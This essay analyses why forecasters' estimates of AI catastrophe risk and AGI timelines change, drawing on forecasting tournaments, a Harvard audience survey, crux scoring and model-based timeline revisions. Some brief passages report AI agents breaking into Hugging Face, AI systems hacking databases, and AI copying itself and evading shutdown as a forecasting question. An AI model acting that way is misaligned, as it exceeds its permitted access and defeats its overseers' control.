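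Readers' scepticism could also encourage exaggeration. Suppose a reader at 1% moves only a quarter of the way towards any expert's number. An expert who believes 10%, and wants the reader to believe it too, would have to say 37%:

*1 + 0.25 × (37 − 1) = 10*

An expert who reasoned this way would be overstating her own estimate so that readers end up with an accurate one. If readers learned she did this, they would discount her estimates even more. Nobody has shown that experts do this, and many would regard it as lying.

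Wanting to seem consistent leads researchers to delay reporting changes in their estimates and then report several at once. Suppose a researcher publishes an estimate of 5%, and her credence then rises by two points every quarter for a year. She doesn't want to seem to waver, so she announces a new figure only when the old one has become embarrassing, at 13%. If a new model came out in the last quarter, people will probably attribute the whole eight-point rise to it, although it contributed at most two points.

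### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best evidence of how informed people respond to each other's opinions on AI risk when they have reasons to take those opinions seriously. From June to October 2022, its 169 experts and superforecasters wrote explanations of their estimates and read one another's. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised that participants would work together on explanations that would persuade others to change their views "in the right direction".

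The organisers couldn't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they paid bonuses for writing explanations that persuaded other participants, for predicting what other participants would say, and for accuracy on questions that would resolve sooner. Astral Codex Ten argues that this design makes it hard to blame bad incentives for the result. Survival until 2100 would barely distinguish a 3% estimate of extinction risk from a 0.4% one, so nobody had much to gain by misreporting their estimate.

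*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The two groups therefore ended with median probabilities of extinction from AI that differed by a factor of about eight.

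People who regarded each other as equally well informed and rational should not have remained so far apart. A superforecaster who learned that a careful expert gave 3% would treat that as some evidence for a higher figure, and the expert would treat the superforecaster's estimate as some evidence for a lower one. Karger and colleagues find the disagreement less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they did not risk being embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they report that the participants most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

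Those participants also overestimated other people's long-range estimates of AI risk. This matters for both learning and conformity, because a person can only follow the opinions she thinks others hold. If a researcher believes that her peers' estimates average 20% when they average 5%, deferring to them could raise her own estimate when knowing the true average would have lowered it.

Alexander's essay quotes a finding that the camps hardly differed on how AI would perform on three benchmarks by 2030. When the institute later asked superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. So most of the gap between the camps didn't come from different expectations about whether such AI would arrive, and arguments about the pace of progress could have closed only a small part of it.

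Participants have offered more ordinary reasons for the stalemate. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. In comments on the institute's announcement, others complained about hurried notes from teammates and waits of more than a week for replies. One thought strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, so the two sides may have differed in community as well as expertise.

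If team loyalty did matter, conformity kept estimates from changing. This is easy to overlook because people usually look for social influence in estimates that have changed. The forecasts alone don't show whether a participant privately moved from 0.4% to 2% but kept her old forecast because her team expected it, or sincerely kept her estimate because everyone around her agreed with her.

Many participants also dropped out of the tournament, which involved months of debate with strangers about existential risk. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left. If the most persuadable experts left early, the result would understate how persuadable experts are in general.

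Three years later, neither side had a clearly better forecasting record for the other to defer to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and that superforecasters did so by more. This gives superforecasters some reason to trust the experts more about the speed of progress, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction.

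### One evening at Harvard

A much shorter event changed people's opinions more. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions for another 13. The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

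Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched, the mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks the changes down by how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Mean change in points |
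|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance. The pattern in the other rows is much more reliable, and lower starting estimates among newcomers don't explain it, because all the groups began at similar levels.

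The study had no control group. A random half of the audience could have answered both surveys before Soares spoke, or heard a talk on another subject between them. The lack of a control group matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little else can happen in an hour. Random variation would also very rarely produce 29 rises and 6 falls, so the event probably raised the answers. But without other versions of the event to compare, nobody can tell whether the arguments, Soares's conviction or the mood of the room was responsible, or how large the rise would have been if Kestin had argued the opposing case at equal length.

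The survey was part of the event, and people who had just spent an hour with the speaker may also have felt that it was polite to agree with him. Anonymity reduces this pressure but does not remove it. People whose estimates moved also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of genuine change. The arguments may have persuaded them, but someone who wanted to give a supportive answer might well have raised both figures.

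The audience was self-selected, so the size of the rise can't be generalized to AI researchers or to people who would never have gone. Another 40 people answered the survey beforehand but not the one afterwards. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The breakdown by familiarity has its own weakness, because the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event. A person who has just heard a striking argument may decide that she had known little about the subject until then. If the people Soares impressed were more likely to call themselves newcomers, the talk would have caused some of the difference between the rows.

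Soares, who gave the talk, and Kestin, who ran the discussion, were the study's two authors. They had a stake in the event seeming worthwhile, and they chose the questions, the analysis and the wording of the conclusions. Nothing in their account suggests that they slanted the result, and they reported the fall among experts and many of the study's limitations. Still, the study would be more convincing if other people had run it, and a follow-up a month later would show how much of the rise lasted.

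Familiarity with the arguments does not seem to fully explain the contrast with the tournament. At Harvard, people who had already heard "a great deal" about the subject moved by only three points, but many of the superforecasters were new to the case for AI extinction, according to Astral Codex Ten, and they did not move either. The superforecasters also started below 1% instead of around 50%, had committed to forecasts that teammates could see, and heard from both sides. A rise from 0.4% to 4% would have been a tenfold change for a superforecaster, but the Harvard form would have recorded it as no change because its lowest option was "under 5%".

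### The changes that people hear about

Studies like these two include people who didn't change their minds, but news reports and interviews mostly leave them out because an unchanged opinion isn't newsworthy. A reporter at Harvard who interviewed only people with new estimates would have met 35 people, 83% of whom would have described a rise. She would have missed the 54 people, a clear majority, whose answers hadn't changed.

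In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters and asked whether they wanted to revise their estimates. They mostly did not, and nobody would have known this if the institute hadn't asked. Over roughly the same period, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6% to 15%, though the people forecasting there may also have changed. Someone who had followed only Metaculus would have thought that the new models had alarmed forecasters generally.

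Selection can also distort how important different causes seem. Suppose 100 researchers raise their estimates because of a new model, and another 100 because of several years' reading. If reporters write about half of the first group's changes and a tenth of the second's, readers will see 50 stories about the model and 10 about reading. Even if every story is accurate, readers will think the model was five times as influential, when the two mattered equally. Interviews like those for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, whose subjects had mostly kept their views, help correct this, but the journalist had to seek out people to whom nothing dramatic had happened.

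Collective statements are even harder to convert into changes in p(doom), since they usually contain no probability. Before the talk at the Harvard event, 93% of the matched attendees agreed with the 2023 statement, in its exact words, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But 43% of the matched attendees put the probability of catastrophe below 40%, so at least 36% did both. Someone whose estimate was 2% could also agree, since many people would consider a 2% chance of extinction a global priority. After the talk, the mean estimate rose by six points, but agreement rose only to 96%.

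Public positions can also move together without anyone publishing a revised estimate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei argued for slowing AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Neither remark contains a probability. Either could have come from someone who had just become more worried, or from someone whose p(doom) hadn't changed in years but who now saw a chance that rivals would slow down too. We can't tell which was true of Altman or Musk from their remarks or from their companies' commercial interests.

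Signatures and endorsements are also prone to cascades, because each one records only a yes and people can see who has already signed. The hundredth person to sign a letter may have thought carefully and independently or may simply trust the first 99, and a reader of the list can't tell which.

### What an incentive does to the evidence

A person can have an incentive to say something and still believe it. A safety researcher whose funding depends on concern about AI may have chosen the field because she was already concerned, and an engineer at an AI company may have joined because she thought the risk was small. But the incentive does make a statement weaker evidence of what the speaker believes.

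Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a researcher has or hasn't become more worried over the past year. Suppose also that 80% of researchers who have become more worried say so publicly and that, without any special incentive, 10% of the others also say they have. If the researcher announces that she is more worried, the odds that it is true are 80 to 10, a probability of 89%. If an incentive to sound worried raises the 10% to 40%, the odds drop to 80 to 40, and the probability to 67%.

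When a researcher announces that she is more worried, that is still evidence that she is, even if she has an incentive to say so. It would be evidence against it only if the incentive made unworried researchers more likely to announce alarm than worried ones, and there is rarely any reason to believe that. A researcher's funding source is therefore far from enough evidence to conclude that she privately thinks the opposite of what she says.

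When researchers have an incentive to stay quiet, an announcement that one of them has become more worried is more convincing, and silence is much less informative. Suppose half of researchers have become more worried, and 40% of them and 2% of the others would announce greater worry despite some harm to themselves. The odds that an announcement is true are then 20 to 1, or 95%. Among researchers who say nothing, 38% have become more worried, since 60% of the worried and 98% of the others keep quiet.

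Like a wording effect, an incentive that shifts both of a researcher's statements by the same number of points cancels out of the reported change. An analyst should therefore look for incentives that changed between the two statements, such as a new job, a sale of shares, or a chief executive's speech that made it safe to sound worried. Suppose loyalty to an employer makes a researcher give an estimate five points lower than she believes. If she leaves the company and then says 20% instead of 10%, half of the ten-point rise could come from speaking more frankly and half from a change in belief. She may also have left because she had become more worried, in which case the change in belief also led her to speak more frankly.

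## Recording the reasons before and during a revision

If a researcher leaves her employer and raises her p(doom) in the same month, an analyst has little evidence of why she raised it except her own account. Forecasters have tried two methods that would make such a change easier to explain. One is to write down beforehand how particular events would affect the estimate. The other is to build the estimate from a list of inputs, so that anyone can change one of them and see what happens to the total.

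### Scoring a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's estimate substantially. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't:

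*0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25*

The average is her present estimate, as the expected-update rule requires. Her expected rise and her expected fall therefore always cancel, and a useful score has to count the size of each move and ignore its direction:

*0.20 × 18.8 + 0.80 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5*

On average, learning the answer would move her by 7.5 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's score, called value of information, also weights each possible change by its likelihood, but the institute reports it as a share of the most that any answer could teach her. An oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%. The usual measure of uncertainty for this purpose is entropy, which is zero for someone who is certain and one for someone at 50%:

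*H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)*

Her entropy is 0.81 now and would average 0.77 once she knew the answer, so resolving the crux would remove about 5% of her uncertainty. A sceptic at 1% might also have a 20% chance of rising, to 3.37%, and otherwise fall to 0.41%. The sceptic's estimate would move by less than one point on average, but the sceptic would lose about 9% of a much smaller uncertainty.

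An event that would greatly change her estimate but is very unlikely gets a low score. If an event had a one-in-1,000 chance of happening and would raise her estimate from 25% to 90%, the average move would be only 0.13 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and left them out of their search. Leaving them out makes sense when choosing what to watch, but it can make a change harder to explain afterwards. Once the unlikely event has happened, the analyst wants to know why her estimate rose to 90%, and a list of the highest-scoring cruxes may not include that event.

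McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used the score to find better warning signs. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which earlier events would change their estimates. A conditional tree shows such answers as branches, each pairing an event with the estimate that would follow it. The team turned the suggested events into 75 questions with checkable answers, and eight skilled forecasters estimated how each answer would change their view.

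The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. It removed 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites (p = .025). One of the popular questions, about machines matching human intelligence, removed only 0.14%. These are rough figures from eight people who were mostly sceptical about AI risk and made some of their forecasts in under a minute. But they are useful for attribution, because if one of the eight later says that human-level AI tripled her p(doom), that will contradict how she expected to react.

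### Eight weeks of recorded disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes between people who already disagreed. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. They used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued online, met in pairs by video and, with the organisers, came up with about 250 possible cruxes.

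The groups ended almost as far apart as they had begun. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's main arguments well.

The participants also gave their reasons while they were still fresh in their minds. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the response of governments and the public to AI, which had become much more visible since the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, which the study didn't count as a catastrophe unless humanity also died out or collapsed. The sixth gave no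 reason. Without these notes, an observer would probably have attributed the lower estimates to eight weeks of argument with sceptics.

One of the three had lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public attitudes that had culminated in a statement by leading figures in AI. This participant was already alarmed and took the experts' alarm as a sign that somebody might act, though the same statement might raise another reader's p(doom).

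The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.48.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a small figure. If two people give an event the same chance, each expects on average to end up where she started, so the gap they should expect afterwards can't be smaller than the gap today. A crux can narrow the expected gap only if they disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose a concerned researcher at 25% gives the event a 50% chance, and would go to 35% if it happened and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% gives it a 10% chance, and would go to 5.5% or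 0.5%. They are 24 points apart now. They would be 29.5 apart if the event happened and 14.5 apart if it didn't. For an onlooker who splits the difference and gives the event a 30% chance, the expected gap is:

*0.30 × 29.5 + 0.70 × 14.5 = 19*

The Forecasting Research Institute says that if one question could settle much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

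Most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The cruxes also show which explanations for a later change would match what people had expected beforehand. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of capability progress were weak cruxes for both groups. The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group cared most about whether researchers could make AI systems safe. Both groups also had a highly informative crux in common, which was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think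 this is probably because trusted peers would have learned something, rather than because people defer to their friends, but the forecasts can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether people update as they said they would

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% and records that she would raise it to 12% if METR made a particular finding. METR then makes that finding, and she raises her estimate to 15%. The record suggests that the finding accounts for seven of the ten points and something else for the other three, unless she misjudged how strongly she would react.

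Even the seven points may not all be due to the finding. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely catastrophe would be if a question resolved positively. If evaluators find that AI can evade shutdown, AI has probably improved in other ways too, and a careful forecaster will have allowed for that. Her 12% therefore reflects the finding and whatever tends to come with it. For the same reason, it is wrong to add the effects of two cruxes that both come true. The institute acknowledges that it doesn't know how its cruxes are correlated, or how people would respond to several at once.

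Most of the institute's questions resolve in 2030, and one of the next steps McCaslin and colleagues list is to check whether forecasters then update as they expected. The data for a check already exist in the Forecasting Research Institute's replication package, *adversarial-collab*, which contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. The organisers can also learn something before 2030, because OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. The agents did not do everything the METR question describes, but the break-in was a real demonstration of AI getting out of control, and the sceptics had said that such demonstrations would lead them to update.

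The closest evidence comes from psychology. For *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), a University of Alabama dissertation, 1,096 psychologists read about studies that other teams were about to repeat on a large scale. They estimated how big each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivial. Some, chosen at random, also predicted how the new results would change their estimates. After seeing the results, the psychologists changed their estimates about as much as they had predicted, but less than Bayesian updating would require if they trusted the new studies.

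This is encouraging about people's ability to forecast their own reactions, but it also shows that people can accurately forecast a reaction that isn't rational. A person who expects to underreact should give different answers to "What will I say if this happens?" and "How likely is catastrophe if this happens?" The first question is more useful for working out what changed someone's estimate. The psychologists had an easier task than an AI researcher would, because a replication measures the effect they had estimated, while connecting METR's tests to extinction takes a long argument.

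Asking people for a prediction might also change what they do later, because someone who has said they would move to 12% may feel bound to do so. A randomly chosen comparison group that makes no predictions can reveal this. Asking afterwards is less reliable. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars in various fields looked back on working with an opponent, about 34% said they or the opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

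### A forecast with its parts on display

The most detailed public record of changing AI forecasts covers timelines, not p(doom). It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes how both men's forecasts have changed since 2018. The table shows the year by which Lifland gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of arriving. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

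| When | Lifland's median for AGI | Reason he gives |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He forgets exactly why, but probably faster progress than expected |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | He forgets, but partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model, and better test scores than he would have guessed |
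| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from two versions of the model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |

His largest change, a 12-year shift between 2022 and 2024, is one of the two whose cause he can't remember. His reasons are specific from December 2024 on, when he had a model to refer to, but those changes were also more recent when he wrote the list.

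The group's new model, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had. Its makers attributed the change more to revisions in the modelling than to new evidence. A reader who saw only the new dates could easily have concluded that AI progress had stalled.

In April 2026 the dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using it. The group cited new measurements, data on new AI models and a change in what the milestone required. The data on new models reflected developments in AI, but new measurements can also change a forecaster's view of models that have been around for months. The requirement is the forecasters' own judgement of how capable an AI must be to count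 as an automated coder, so changing it moves the date even if AI itself hasn't changed.

A simpler calculation that Kokotajlo has used since then shows how an itemised model can separate such causes. He estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, so the extra speed is 1. He expects the extra speed to double every five months, and thinks coding will be automated when programmers are 20 times as fast, an extra speed of 19:

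*5 × log₂ (19 / 1) ≈ 21 months*

If the doubling time were 3.5 months, the wait would be about 15 months. If the requirement were 32 times instead of 20, the wait would be about 25 months. Anyone can recalculate the wait after changing one of these numbers. If both change, the share of the difference attributed to each depends on which is changed first, as with arrival dates and danger.

Itemising doesn't remove judgement from the inputs, and a number that looks like a measurement can include other people's opinions. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used five, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher who felt that progress was slower.

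The forecasters also adjust what comes out of the model. In April 2025 two versions of it gave 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be confused or leave things out. In January 2026 he put the automated coder about 1.5 years later than the new model did, but put AGI 1.5 years earlier, because he thought the model underestimated how fast progress would be once AI had automated coding. His forecast is therefore a sum:

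*stated date = model's date + adjustment*

For coding, his adjustment shrank from 2–3 years to about 1.5 years. If we ignore the small difference between the milestones, his own forecast moved later by less than the model's did.

Later in 2026 the forecasters found that they had not all been answering the same question. Their supporting material implied that the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some forecasters had been assuming no slowdown. They decided to base future forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who compares dates from before and after that decision has to account for the change in the question.

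### What the newspapers compared

When the December model came out, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. According to the AI Futures Project, the newspapers compared two kinds of number. The old figure, 2027, was the mode, the single most likely year. The new figure, which is closer to a median, came from running the model with a middle value for each input.

A forecast's most likely year for AGI can differ by years from its median, the year when the total probability passes 50%. Suppose someone gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving in 2026, 14% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030. A newspaper that printed 2027 one year and 2030 the next would report a three-year delay, although she had not changed her mind.

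Some of the articles also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using Lifland's inputs. The group accepts that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had nonetheless moved from 2028 to December 2030 in nine months.

He had pushed back his median estimates of when AI would reach certain abilities, but *The Guardian*'s headline described him as delaying the "timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". A later date for those abilities need not mean a lower p(doom).

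### Eleven claims and one correction

The forum writer whose estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% did itemise p(doom). The writer multiplied the chances that the eleven reassuring claims are false to get an inside view, the figure before any correction. Raising the probability of one claim from 20% to 30% would shrink that figure by an eighth, because the chance that the claim is false would fall from 80% to 70%.

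The inside view rose by only 4.7 points because some changes in the claims raised it and others lowered it. AI progress made the writer more confident that AGI would come soon. AI systems had hacked into databases while admitting that this was wrong, which weakened the claim that intelligence brings moral goodness. But a year of alarming but limited incidents had made AI companies and governments pay attention, and the writer became more hopeful that people would catch and stop a dangerous system in time.

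The writer's view of survival changed more than the 4.7-point rise in the total chance of doom suggests. The chance of coming close to doom and pulling back doubled, from 7.28% to 14.58%, while the chance of avoiding it by a wide margin fell from 55.18% to 43.20%.

The correction towards the superforecasters' 0.88%, applied after the claims, mattered far more. The writer cut its weight from 80% to 60%, and keeping it at 80% in the new formula would have given 9.1% instead of 17.42%. The writer calls the weight largely arbitrary and mentions logarithmic blending as an alternative. Averaging the log odds with the same 60% weight gives about 4.9%, not far above the previous year's 3.38%. Both calculations use the same eleven claims, superforecasters' figure and weight, so the 12.5-point difference between 4.9% and 17.42% comes entirely from the averaging method.

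The correction did bring in some evidence. The writer trusted superforecasters less partly because they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That is a reason to give their forecasts less weight, but it doesn't determine how much less.

### Prices around a release

Investors record their reactions every time they trade, so an economist can compare prices shortly before and after a company releases an AI model, when little else has had time to change. This method, called an event study, avoids the problem of having four possible causes in eleven weeks. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi published one in 2025 on major AI releases of 2023 and 2024. They found that yields on long-term US bonds typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks.

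It is much harder to say which belief had changed. In a standard simplified model, the interest rate depends on several expectations at once:

*interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of catastrophe + γ × expected growth − allowance for uncertain growth*

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People save less if they expect to be richer later or think they may not live to spend their savings, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. If γ is 1, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the interest rate could mean that investors have lowered their forecast of growth by that amount, or their estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi interpret the falls as lower expected growth, a lower perceived chance of extreme outcomes (extraordinary abundance as well as extinction), or both.

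Prices also respond only to the part of a release that investors had not expected. A powerful model could lower yields because investors had hoped for, or feared, an even more powerful one. And bond traders aren't AI researchers, so their reaction is weak evidence of why a researcher's p(doom) changed. But a survey could use the same timing to rule out most other causes, by questioning a random half of a group of researchers the day before a release and the other half a few days after it.

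### Models that follow beliefs

Researchers can trace exactly why a model's output changed. But this explains a change in someone's belief only if they based the belief on the model, and sometimes people adjust the model to fit what they already believe. The forum writer first discounted the inside view in 2025 because 37.5% "seemed far too high". This correction began as a way to bring the total closer to what already felt right, and the writer has since rejected most of it.

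Kokotajlo noticed something similar in February 2025, when his median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028. He mainly credited an argument that Lifland and a colleague had been developing, but added that he probably found it convincing because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown", meaning that AI companies were gaining less from the first, largest stage of training. By August 2025, months before the new model came out, he had moved his median to the end of 2029, so the finished model can't have caused that part of the change.

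The forecasters have acknowledged that they may unconsciously choose inputs that confirm their existing views. When they set inputs later in 2026, they tried not to look at the results first, though Lifland had seen results from a simplified version of the model. This precaution is sensible, but people who work with a model for months can often guess how an input will change the result.

Correcting an error in a model's formula is a better test of whether a person's forecast depends on the model. The correction reveals nothing new about AI, so if the forecast changes in response, it depended on the model. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 looks like a case of this, but he also cited the evidence about programmers, and his list doesn't show how much of the two-year change came from each. He could have separated them by writing down a new median after the correction and another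 after reading the evidence.
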